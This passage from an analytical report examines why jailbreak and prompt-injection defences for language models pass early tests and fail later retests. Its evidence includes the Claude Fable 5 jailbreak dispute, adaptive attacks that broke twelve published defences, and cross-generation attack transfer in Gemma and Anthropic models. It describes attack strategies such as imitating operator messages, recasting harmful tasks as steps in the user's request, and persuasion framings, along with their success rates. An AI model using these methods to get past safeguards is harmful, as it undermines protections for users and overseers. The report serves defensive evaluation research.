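Testers can also try the new method on a close relative of the lost model, such as an earlier version that is still available. Angell and colleagues compared every pair of their 20 models, measuring similarity by how alike the two models' internal representations of 10,000 harmless prompts were. They found no highly similar pair in which a jailbreak's strength on one model poorly predicted its success on the other. If the new method works on a close relative, the lost version probably had the weakness too. But the relative would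 lack the bank's filters and instructions, so the complete chatbot might still have resisted the attack.

If none of this settles the question, the bank should report that the weakness exists now and that nobody knows whether it existed during the first exercise. The bank has to repair the weakness either way, but it will not know whether its testing or its updates were at fault.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

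Outsiders who attack a commercial model usually have no snapshot of it and may not know which model answered them. Both problems complicated the dispute over Claude Fable 5, as did a disagreement about what counts as a jailbreak.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It shared an underlying model with Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 relied heavily on classifiers, separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answered the blocked requests. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its staff and outside testers, including the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

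Shortly after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed the restrictions. The hacker published screenshots and said the method had extracted useful information on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic said that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources and gave no meaningful added ability to cause harm. It also said that the hacker had got past the model's own refusals but had not disabled the separate classifiers.

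SecurityWeek did not independently confirm either side's account. An output could have come from another model, for example through the fallback to Opus 4.8, and a screenshot alone may not show that. The two sides also defined a jailbreak differently. The hacker counted any useful information on a restricted subject, while Anthropic required meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack, so a reply the hacker considered a jailbreak could be harmless by Anthropic's standard. In *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, Schneier (2026) nevertheless treated the bypass as fact.

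Three days after the launch, Anthropic took Fable 5 offline. The better evidence points to a report by Amazon researchers as the trigger, although 0DIN blamed Pliny's jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) both identify the Amazon report as the trigger, and neither mentions Pliny. According to Axios, Amazon took the report to administration officials on the night of 11 June, and at least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning. Fortune (2026) reported that officials then told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. On the evening of 12 June, the government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

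Anthropic confirmed that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The disagreement was over how much this mattered. Anthropic said that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code. Anthropic shared the report with Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents.

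Axios' other sources said the report showed access to parts of Mythos that posed a national security threat. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* went further and described a workaround that opened the stronger model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic had an interest in downplaying the finding, but it named the models that could reproduce the results, and an outside expert who had read the report supported its view. The officials' case is harder to assess because, according to Anthropic, their letter gave no specific details of the concern.

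Amazon's researchers probably found a missed weakness rather than a new one. Fable 5 had been public for only two days when Amazon called officials, and neither Anthropic nor Axios reported that anyone had weakened its safeguards in that time. If the bypass was as narrow as Anthropic said, it did not contradict the earlier tests, whose only reported result was that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

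The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests. That result covers only one repair, and Anthropic gave no matching figure for the old safeguards. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards, which is the comparison between systems that a crossed design needs. However, Anthropic reported only that the centre's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

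Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scale rates a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could obtain it. Amazon's finding would score low on added ability if weaker models can do the same work, as Anthropic says, and much higher if it unlocked Mythos's full cyber abilities.

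## Defences and deployed systems that passed and later failed

Years before anyone red-teamed a chatbot, researchers were overturning one another's passing test results on image classifiers, programs that identify what a picture shows. A change too slight for a person to notice can make a classifier misidentify a picture, and a picture changed this way is called an adversarial example. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers published many defences against adversarial examples, and others soon broke a large number of them.

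### Image classifiers, 2017 to 2020

Some early defences were detectors, which relied on altered pictures differing measurably from natural ones. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven recent papers. Many missed altered pictures even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector, and an attacker who knew about it broke all ten. These attacks search for the picture with the best numerical score. A score that rewards only fooling the classifier may produce pictures that the detector catches, so Carlini and Wagner chose a score to suit each defence. The original tests had not included an attacker who knew the defence and planned around it.

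A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed how to get around seven of nine defences accepted by a leading machine-learning conference. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the paper appeared at another conference three months after the first.

The usual attack on an image classifier calculates a gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error, and then changes the pixels to increase that error. Many of the 2018 defences spoiled the gradient. The textbook lists three ways to do this: making the gradient wrong or impossible to calculate, adding randomness, and passing the picture through so many stages that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control. Pictures that fooled the classifier still existed, but the usual attack could no longer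 find them. Athalye and colleagues developed a separate technique for each kind of spoiled gradient. The original tests had relied on attacks that needed a good gradient, so passing them did not show whether a defence was strong or had only broken the attack.

By 2020, researchers who proposed a defence knew that they should attack it adaptively. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) nevertheless broke thirteen defences whose original tests had included adaptive attacks, but not good enough ones. People are probably not the best red team for their own work, because someone who has spent a year building a defence, and whose paper depends on its surviving, may be tempted to stop at the first adaptive attack that fails.

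A defence can also look strong because the attack used to test it was badly configured. To address this, Croce and Hein (2020) built a standard ensemble of varied attacks with no settings for the tester to choose. This gave every defence the same minimum test and removed one source of false passes. But the ensemble is fixed, so the error rate it finds is only a lower bound on the worst case, and a defence with an unusual design may need its own attack.

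Two of the nine conference defences withstood the 2018 retest. Nasr and colleagues attribute meaningful robustness to one approach, adversarial training in which the trainer keeps generating new attacks against the model as it learns. However, this protects the model only against the kind of attack the trainer generates.

### Twelve defences for language models

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues argued that people testing defences for language models had forgotten most of these lessons. Many used a fixed list of old jailbreaks or prompt injections that had worked on some earlier model. Others ran a general-purpose attack program on a small budget without adapting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues retested 12 recent defences and broke all of them, most with attack success rates above 90%. For most of the 12, the original papers had reported rates near zero.

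Three of the 12 defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the text that the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Another three train the model on examples of attacks. Four are filters, including Google's commercial Model Armor. The other two depend on the attacker not knowing a secret. One of these, MELON, runs the task a second time with a dummy request in place of the user's and raises an alarm if the model takes any of the same actions.

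The team used four families of attack, which all propose candidates, score them, keep the best and use those to produce the next batch. Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to choose changes, as the image attacks did. Nasr and colleagues consider them unreliable for text and used one against only one defence. Reinforcement learning trains an attacker model to produce better attempts by rewarding promising ones. Search methods keep a pool of candidates and have a language model write variations on them. The fourth family is human attackers, and more than 500 people entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. The team chose the families that looked most promising for each defence, so it did not test every defence with all four.

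Meta-SecAlign, the injection-resistant model that the *Claudini* agents also attacked, showed one of the largest changes. Its developers had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent carries out simulated office, travel and banking tasks while reading text that an attacker has planted. The search attack succeeded 96% of the time on a selection of those tasks. Circuit Breakers, a method of training models against jailbreaks, failed on every harmful request when the team attacked it using reinforcement learning.

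When MELON protected the model Llama-3.3-70B, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time if the attacker knew nothing about how MELON worked, and 95% of the time if the attacker knew everything in the MELON paper and its code. Publishing a defence that depends on a secret can therefore weaken it.

Nasr and colleagues also ran AgentDojo's static attack, a fixed template, on the same combinations of model and defence. Here are the success rates for two of their four models.

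| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
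| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so the static test could not measure what a defence added to that model. Anyone who tested one of these defences this way would have got a perfect result and might well have credited the defence.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the static attack was a little more informative. The search attack succeeded least often against PIGuard and MELON, the two defences the static attack never got past, but it still succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard and 89% against MELON. MELON's rate was only a point below those of two of the other filters. With PIGuard, the agent also completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without it.

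Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompt-based defences made the models no more robust than having no defence. The Gemini figures support this, but the GPT-5 Mini figures are less clear, since the attack success rate was 75% without a defence and 47% with Spotlighting. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce such a gap if the 80 cases in the benchmark selection were independent, but many of them resemble one another, and the search attack's results vary a lot from run to run. Spotlighting may have given GPT-5 Mini some protection, though far less than the 0% in the static test suggested.

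The successful attacks suggest why the original tests were too easy. Prompt Sandwiching reminds the model of the user's request, which should help if an injection works by distracting the model. Some of the new attacks instead presented the malicious task as a necessary step in fulfilling that request, so the reminder made little difference. The training-based defences had a similar problem. They taught models to resist a particular set of attacks, and the reinforcement-learning attacker mostly succeeded by imitating messages from the system's operator.

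As a group, the competitors did even better than the programs. Both people and the search program attacked 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the people, because it treats up to several hundred of them as a single attacker and gives the program only one run. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

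In one travel scenario, the success rate per submission against GPT-5 was 0.0%, with or without a defence. Nasr and colleagues report that human competitors beat every challenge. If that includes this one, some submissions succeeded, but fewer than one in 2,000.

### What an attacker can afford

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. They argue that a defence is not truly secure if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. The insurer might object that its customers don't own clusters. A defence that keeps out everyone with an ordinary account and a weekend to spare may be worth buying even if a research laboratory can break it. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, since they consider filters useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

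The attacks did not need the whole budget, which weakens the objection. When the search attack worked, the median number of queries before its first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and the defence. It had up to 800 queries for each case but usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. These medians exclude the cases where it never succeeded, and they don't count the work of the other language models that wrote and scored the candidates. The program also had access to the filters' confidence scores, which a customer would not have. Even so, almost anyone could send a few dozen queries.

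*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by researchers mainly at the data company Scale AI, tested four defences on a small model. Experienced red-teamers had up to 30 minutes each to jailbreak the model with one of the defences in place, using 240 harmful requests. Up to three people could try each request, and both human reviewers and a language model checked the successes. Successful attempts took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence.

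For three of the defences, Li and colleagues also ran six automated attacks and counted a request as broken if any of the six succeeded. Human red-teamers still broke 20 to 65 percentage points more of the requests. The fourth defence, CYGNET, was a closed system, and its original paper had reported a 0% attack success rate. The red-teamers broke it on 70% of the requests. Li and colleagues warn against comparing those two figures directly, because they could not run the automated attacks on CYGNET. CYGNET had also done better than one of the other defences against automated attacks but did worse against people, so the ranking of the defences depended on the attack method.

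The automated attacks all used a single message, while the human attackers could hold a conversation, and about 92% of their successful jailbreaks took more than one turn. The study changed both the type of attacker and the length of the exchange, so it cannot show how much each contributed. But the original tests clearly left out multi-turn conversations, which any customer can have.

A red team's expertise matters as well as its time. Most of the red-teamers had tested at least three leading language models before those models were released, so they could do more in half an hour than an ordinary customer could. But when they tried to recover biological knowledge that developers had trained a model to forget, 30 minutes was too short because they lacked the technical background. The researchers removed the limit, and the team spent 240 hours on 43 questions and beat the combined automated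 attacks by 26 percentage points.

The academic retests also rely heavily on rare skill. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote the 2017 and 2018 studies, the 2020 study that broke thirteen defences, and Nasr and colleagues' paper. He is one of the most practised attackers in the field, so a defence that he breaks may hold out longer against others.

Access can be a larger obstacle than money. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) broke eight defences with success rates above 50%, but the attacker could inspect both the model and the defence, and tuned a separate string of text for each test case using the user's exact request. Someone who plants an injection in a product review would seldom know what the user will ask.

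With that much access, adapting the attacks made them much more effective. One of the eight defences, a filter, caught 61% of the original attacks on each of two agents, but only 1% of the adapted attacks on one agent and 10% on the other. On the undefended agent built with Llama3-8B, the original attacks succeeded only 9% of the time, yet the adapted ones succeeded more than half the time against every defence the team tried on that agent. Zhan and colleagues showed that the weaknesses exist, but their results give little indication of how many real attackers could find them.

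### Whether the retesters chose easy targets

Both of the 2025 studies may have retested only weak defences, in which case breaking all of them would be expected. Zhan and colleagues used two small models and 100 test cases. They also set up the defences themselves, and their versions may have been weaker than the best available. However, their standard for success was unusually clear, because an attack counted only if the agent called the tools the attacker wanted.

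Nasr and colleagues left out "plan-then-execute" defences, in which the agent chooses its actions before it reads any untrusted text, so an injection arrives too late to change the plan. The attacks would have been bound to fail against these designs in most of the scenarios. Nasr and colleagues point out that such designs suit only a limited set of tasks and make the agent less useful. For example, an agent that has to read an email to find out what to do next cannot plan everything beforehand.

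The studies cannot show that every defence fails, because the 12 defences were not a random sample and the class left out probably includes some of those most likely to survive. Even if the sample had been random, breaking all 12 would show only, with 95% confidence, that no more than about 22% of published defences could survive the same kind of attack.

These results give good reason to distrust a near-zero attack success rate on a static test. The possibility that the defences were weak hardly changes this, because the original tests should have revealed any weakness and most did not. A company choosing a defence usually has only the original test results, so it needs a test that can distinguish weak defences from strong ones.

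### Retests of released models

The suspicion is also weaker when the target is a leading company's product. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a retest of the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This model had been among the best at resisting the attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) developed new attacks specifically for it, using some of the benchmark's office tasks and keeping others for the final test. In that test, the benchmark's strongest attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

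The model was the same in both tests, so the rise came from the new method. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, messaging and banking settings, though the red-teamers had not designed them for those settings. An attacker may not need to know much about the product a company has built on the model. But the agent ran in a simulation, and a company's own filters might have stopped some attacks.

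Claude 3.5 Sonnet's October version had also resisted the older attacks much better than its predecessor. CAISI does not report trying the new attacks on the predecessor, so it is unclear whether the update made the model harder to attack in general or only more resistant to the older attacks.

CAISI separately examined five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to an untrusted address to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% when the red-teamers tried each attack once and 80% when they tried it 25 times. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost always succeed. About a fifth of the cases therefore probably resisted every attempt, while some that survived one attempt did not survive repeated attempts.

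In 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated attack had produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Over 3,700 hours of human red-teaming had previously produced only one fully successful attack. The automated attack took UK AISI months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. Anthropic had designed the classifiers to stop less skilled attackers with smaller budgets. UK AISI also used accounts that were exempt from bans, whereas an ordinary attacker would have had to get past account monitoring and would probably have been banned after repeated warnings.

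### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on models the other had already released, and they published the results on 27 August. The exchange applied new methods to existing systems, but neither report compares its results with an earlier test that the model had passed, so the exchange cannot show that a developer's own tests had missed something. Both companies also relaxed some of the filters outside the models, so the findings do not apply directly to ChatGPT or the Claude app.

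*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half of the exercise. The main tool was a program built on Claude that held long simulated conversations with each model. The misuse scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful requests, including planning terrorist attacks, when their standing instructions encouraged them to cooperate. The simulated user usually only had to ask. OpenAI's o3 was much more cautious, and Claude Opus 4 fell in between.

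Bowman and colleagues then used a second program, which chose its own lines of attack and made many short attempts instead of holding long conversations. It ran 50 times on each model and found ways to get harmful help from all four OpenAI models and both Claude models. This time o3 did no better than the Claude models. A team that used only the first program might have concluded that o3 was safer in general.

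These comparisons are rough. A Claude model gave the scores, and the first program's results depended on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 opening scenarios. Anthropic had also built its tools for Claude, and the OpenAI models sometimes made mistakes with an unfamiliar format. Bowman and colleagues do not think those mistakes substantially affected the findings on misuse.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguises. Both models resisted most of the disguises but were most vulnerable when a harmful request was presented as a question about the past. Both also failed a few undisguised questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini scored slightly better, but after reading the replies, OpenAI's researchers attributed most of this gap to the automated judge, which had counted some tactful refusals as compliance.

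In another of OpenAI's tests, the Claude models did slightly better than o3 at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to talk them out of it. OpenAI had expected them to do well, because its red-teamers had developed the user's messages against OpenAI's own models and the test replayed those messages word for word. This static attack was not tailored to the Claude models, so their good result is weak evidence that they would resist red-teamers who had time to adapt.

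### Failed attacks that nobody publishes

A team that spends three months failing to break a famous defence may move on to an easier target without publishing, whereas a successful break is an obvious subject for a paper. It is unclear how often this happens, because unpublished failures are hard to count.

Results such as 12 broken defences out of 12, or eight out of eight, are poor estimates of how often defences fail in general, because research teams may write papers only about the defences they break. If teams attack 30 defences, break 15 and report only those 15, readers will see 15 failures in 15 retests, although half of the defences survived. A successful attack still shows that a defence has a weakness, however many failed attacks go unreported.

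The problem is smaller when someone else chooses the targets. Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences that a conference had selected, so readers would have noticed if they had left out the two they failed to break. Seven of the nine failed (78%), but with so few defences the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 97%. The figure also describes image classifiers in 2018, and the rate for today's language models could be quite different. FAR.AI's leaderboard offers similar protection against selective reporting, because it includes the models for which the team found no universal jailbreak.

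Successful attacks can go unreported too. A criminal who gets past a bank's filter has good reason to keep quiet, and a developer who finds a hole in its safeguards may fix it without telling anyone. For deployed systems, the published record could therefore be too pessimistic or too optimistic, and the retests alone are not enough to tell which.

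## Successive model versions under the same attacks

An update can leave a weakness in place, remove it or add a new one, and researchers can use the crossed design to distinguish these outcomes only if someone kept the old version. Old versions of open-weight models remain available because anyone who downloaded one still has exactly what the developer released, so researchers can try attacks developed against one generation on the others. Forward transfer is the success of attacks developed against an older model when used on a newer one, and it means that a weakness survived the update. Backward transfer is the success of attacks developed against a newer model when used on an older one, and it means that the older model already had the weakness, even if no one had found it.

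### Four generations of Gemma

Mitra (2026), in *Cross-Generational Transfer of Adversarial Attacks Reveals Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment in LLMs*, measured both kinds of transfer across four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. The models Mitra chose were released from 2024 to 2026 and increase in size from 7 billion to 31 billion parameters.

An evolutionary search program wrote the attacks. It keeps a grid of 288 cells, one for each combination of a strategy (such as role-play or a false claim of authority), a text encoding and a category of harm. Each cell holds the highest-scoring attack of its kind so far. In each of 200 rounds, the program makes 50 new attacks by altering or combining those in the grid, then tests them on the model. The result is an archive of varied attacks tuned to that model. Mitra ran the search three times on each model generation, with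 a different random seed each time, and replayed every archive on the other three generations. A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, judged all the replies.

When tuned to the model they were tested on, the attacks succeeded 59.4% of the time on Gemma 1, 45.5% on Gemma 2, 68.7% on Gemma 3 and 33.9% on Gemma 4. Gemma 3 was easier to break than Gemma 2, and Gemma 4 was the hardest to break.

Attacks tuned to other Gemma generations succeeded about 49 to 52% of the time on Gemma 1, 44 to 46% on Gemma 3, and 14 to 18% on Gemma 4. The generation they were tuned to made little difference. On Gemma 3, for instance, the success rate was 45.5% for attacks tuned to Gemma 1, 44.5% for those tuned to Gemma 2, and 45.5% for those tuned to Gemma 4.

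About half of the attacks tuned to newer models worked on the oldest one. Gemma 1 has not changed since its release, so if the judge's verdicts are correct, it had those weaknesses at release. It is much less clear that the newer attacks found anything an earlier test would have missed, because the same program generated all the archives and was even more successful when it attacked Gemma 1 directly. To show that a new method had exposed an overlooked weakness, Mitra would have needed an older method that failed on Gemma 1.

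Much of the backward transfer could consist of requests that Gemma 1 would have answered without any attack. Mitra sent each model 400 harmful requests without evolution, and reports that evolution added 7 to 14 percentage points to the success rate. By subtraction, the plain requests worked on Gemma 1 about 45 to 52% of the time, roughly as often as the attacks transferred from newer generations. On Gemma 3 the plain requests apparently did better than the transferred attacks, perhaps because a disguise that works on one model confuses another. These comparisons are rough because the two tests used different mixes of requests.

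Mitra also claims that static benchmarks would entirely miss the rise and fall across generations. This is hard to reconcile with the same baseline, where the plain requests also followed that pattern.

On Gemma 4, replaying the old archives gave a success rate of 14 to 18%, while a fresh search with the same program gave 33.9%. A team that had only rerun its old attacks would have reported about half the success rate the program could achieve after adapting to the new model.

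### How far to trust the Gemma figures

The three seeds changed only the course of the search, but sometimes this greatly changed the result. On cybercrime requests, the three searches against Gemma 4 ended with success rates of 2.8%, 50.0% and 91.7%. The model, program and budget were the same each time. A team that ran the search only once could have concluded that Gemma 4 resists almost all attacks of this kind, or almost none.

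The overall averages are steadier. In Mitra's statistical test, the rise from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 is significant at the usual 5% level, but the fall from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 is not. That is odd, because the fall is larger and the results for Gemma 4 vary less. Both changes are significant in an ordinary t-test on the published averages and spreads. Neither test measures how the models would compare with different requests or a different judge.

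The reliability of the judge is a bigger concern. Mitra had a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, rescore 52 replies. The two judges agreed 96% of the time on whether Gemma had refused, but their agreement on whether a reply was harmful was little better than chance (a kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). For example, the small judge rated every copyright reply harmful, while the large one rated half of them harmful. The overall order of the generations may well be right, because the same judge scored them all. The figures for single categories are less trustworthy, including the most striking one, a jump in misinformation from 29% on Gemma 2 to 99% on Gemma 3.

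Mitra suspects that Gemma 3 got worse because the redesign that first let the family handle images disturbed its safety training. Gemma 4 also handles images and did best, so image handling alone can't explain the decline. Mitra allows that Google may have changed its training data or methods, or that a more capable model may have more weaknesses for the search to exploit. The results can't show which explanation is right, because the study covers only one family and its models also differ in size.

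### Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

Outsiders can rarely keep a copy of a commercial model, so they have to test each version while the developer still offers it. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, did this with three Anthropic models. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 are successive versions of one product, but Opus 4.8 belongs to a separate line.

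The test used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from privacy to child safety, and four attack methods. In tree search, an attacker model writes several versions of a request, keeps the promising ones and develops them over three steps. In repeated rewriting, the attacker model revises a prompt after each refusal. In persuasion, it recasts the request once, for example as a question from an authority, without adapting it to the target's response. The last method applies six fixed disguises, such as encodings and ready-made role-play templates.

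A fast automated scorer flagged apparent successes, and a panel of five models from five companies then judged them. Franco counted a jailbreak only if at least four of the five models rated the reply harmful.

| Method | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search and persuasion combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
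| Repeated rewriting (partial) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

The combined row is the fairest of the three comparisons because each model faced both methods on every request. Repeated rewriting covered only some of the categories, and these differed between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

Franco concludes that adaptive attacks still work and that static ones have almost stopped working. The first claim is well supported, but the second depends on what counts as static. Persuasion is static in the usual sense because it never uses the target's replies, and it did almost as well as tree search against Fable 5.1. Anthropic seems to have blocked fixed disguises rather than static attacks in general. Part of the gap between disguises and tree search also comes from the budget, since one tree search may send a few dozen prompts and counts as a single attempt.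 Persuasion sends only one prompt, yet it worked more than ten times as often as disguises on both models tested with disguises.

The adaptive attacks also often succeeded early. Just over half of tree search's successes against the two Fable models came at the first of its three steps.

### Did Fable 5.1 get worse?

On the combined figures, Fable 5.1 was three times as easy to break as its predecessor. But Franco tested it some months after the other two models and used a newer attacker model, because the original was no longer the strongest available. Both the attacker and the target therefore differ in this comparison.

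Franco gives several reasons to think the attacker explains little of the gap. One is that a stronger attacker should help every method about equally, whereas the gap is wide for persuasion and "exactly zero" for tree search once empty replies are left out. But Franco's own table gives tree-search rates, without empty replies, of 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1, so the gap is small but not zero. The assumption of equal help is also doubtful. Persuasion gets one try and depends entirely on how well the attacker writes, while tree search can recover from a poor first draft, so a better writer might well help persuasion most.

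Franco makes a better argument from the child-safety requests, where successes under tree search fell from 10.2% on Fable 5 to 5.5% on Fable 5.1. A stronger attacker should not make a model look safer, so the drop suggests that Anthropic really improved Fable 5.1 in that category. The drop can't show how much of the increase in other categories is real.

Franco considers the direction of the change defensible but its size uncertain, and says that rerunning Fable 5 with the newer attacker would settle the question. Persuasion could be checked with less work. Its messages don't depend on the target's replies, so Franco could send the ones written for Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 unchanged. If they worked much better on Fable 5.1, the cause would be the model rather than the newer attacker.

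The ranking also depends partly on how many of the panel's five votes are required to confirm a success. Fable 5 was the hardest to break whether Franco required one vote or all five. But Opus 4.8 was the easiest to break when one or two votes were required, and Fable 5.1 was the easiest when three or more were. The judges varied widely in strictness. Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed 20% of the apparent successes, and GPT-6 Astra Pro confirmed 66.5%.

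Fable 5 also returned no text in 44% of the attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. With those attempts excluded, tree search succeeded about as often on Fable 5 (9.7%) as on Opus 4.8 (10.1%), and Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage under tree search came largely from declining to engage. That may be right, but an attacker who gets an empty reply has still failed, so the success rates across all attempts are the right measure of how safe the deployed system is. The rates that exclude empty replies indicate the possible risk if someone found a way past whatever produces those replies.

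The models failed on different subjects, which a single ranking does not show. Opus 4.8 failed most often on technical requests, with a combined rate of 26.7% for phishing and ransomware and 21.9% for software exploits. Both Fable models had rates near zero on these. Fable 5.1's worst subject was psychological manipulation, at 45.6%, and Fable 5's was misinformation, at 21.7%. A company that moved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5.1 would have been better protected against technical misuse but more exposed to psychological manipulation.

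### The same 1,500 attacks on seven models

FAR.AI's leaderboard avoids the problem of a changing attacker because its attacks never adapt. Timm and colleagues tried the same 1,500 combinations of 67 techniques on every model. The techniques include 23 ways to carry the harmful request, 21 additions such as a persona, 17 ways to transform the text, and six scripted follow-up messages.

The first edition, from July 2026, covers five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. For Grok 4.5, 63 of the 1,000 random combinations (about 6%) were universal jailbreaks, compared with 385 of the 500 that an experienced red-teamer chose (77%). For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of the random combinations (about 2%) and 231 of the red-teamer's (about 46%) were universal jailbreaks.

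Neither set contained a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, or for two earlier models from the same companies, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

Timm and colleagues also tested Grok 4.3, about two weeks before testing its successor, Grok 4.5. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, but none of them worked well enough on Grok 4.5 to count as universal. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 or more, and the random combinations produced more on Grok 4.5 overall. Because both models faced identical attacks, a stronger attacker can't explain the increase. The two tests had different limits on reply length, but Timm and colleagues found signs of cut-off replies in fewer than 0.1% of cases.

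A security vendor's ranking shows the same pattern. In F5 Labs' *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not*, Grok 4.5 scores 45.20 for security, the lowest of any model listed, while Grok 4.3 scores 70.28. The vendor uses its own scoring, so this is only modest support.

The leaderboard cannot show whether Anthropic's and OpenAI's newer models are stronger, because the old and new versions both scored zero. Franco's adaptive attacks produced different results for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which is a good reason to include some attacks that at least one of the versions fails.

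### How both results on Fable 5 can be right

Franco used tree search and persuasion to elicit 426 confirmed harmful replies from Fable 5, while Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for it. The two findings are compatible, mainly because a model can give individual harmful replies without being vulnerable to a universal jailbreak.

A model can be vulnerable to many attacks that each work on a few requests without being vulnerable to any single attack that works on most. Suppose an attacker can get answers to one in 20 harmful requests by rewriting each request separately until something works. Franco would record a 5% success rate. Timm and colleagues would record nothing, because no single combination would reach their 75% threshold.

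FAR.AI's 75% standard is stricter than it appears because its automated judges miss about 24% of real successes. If they missed successes evenly across all requests, a combination that truly worked on 90% of them would score only about 69% and would not count. But the misses may well cluster in borderline replies, which would make the effect smaller for a strong jailbreak.

The attacks also differed. Most of Fable 5's failures in Franco's test came from tree search, which FAR.AI excluded because of its cost. The Italian attacks most similar to FAR.AI's were the fixed disguises, which produced only 17 confirmed successes in 46,956 attempts on Fable 5.

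The two studies overlap mainly in cybersecurity, where their results nearly agree. Franco's tree search succeeded on four of about 725 cyber requests to Fable 5, and persuasion succeeded on none. The weaknesses Franco found were mostly in subjects FAR.AI did not test, such as misinformation and market manipulation.

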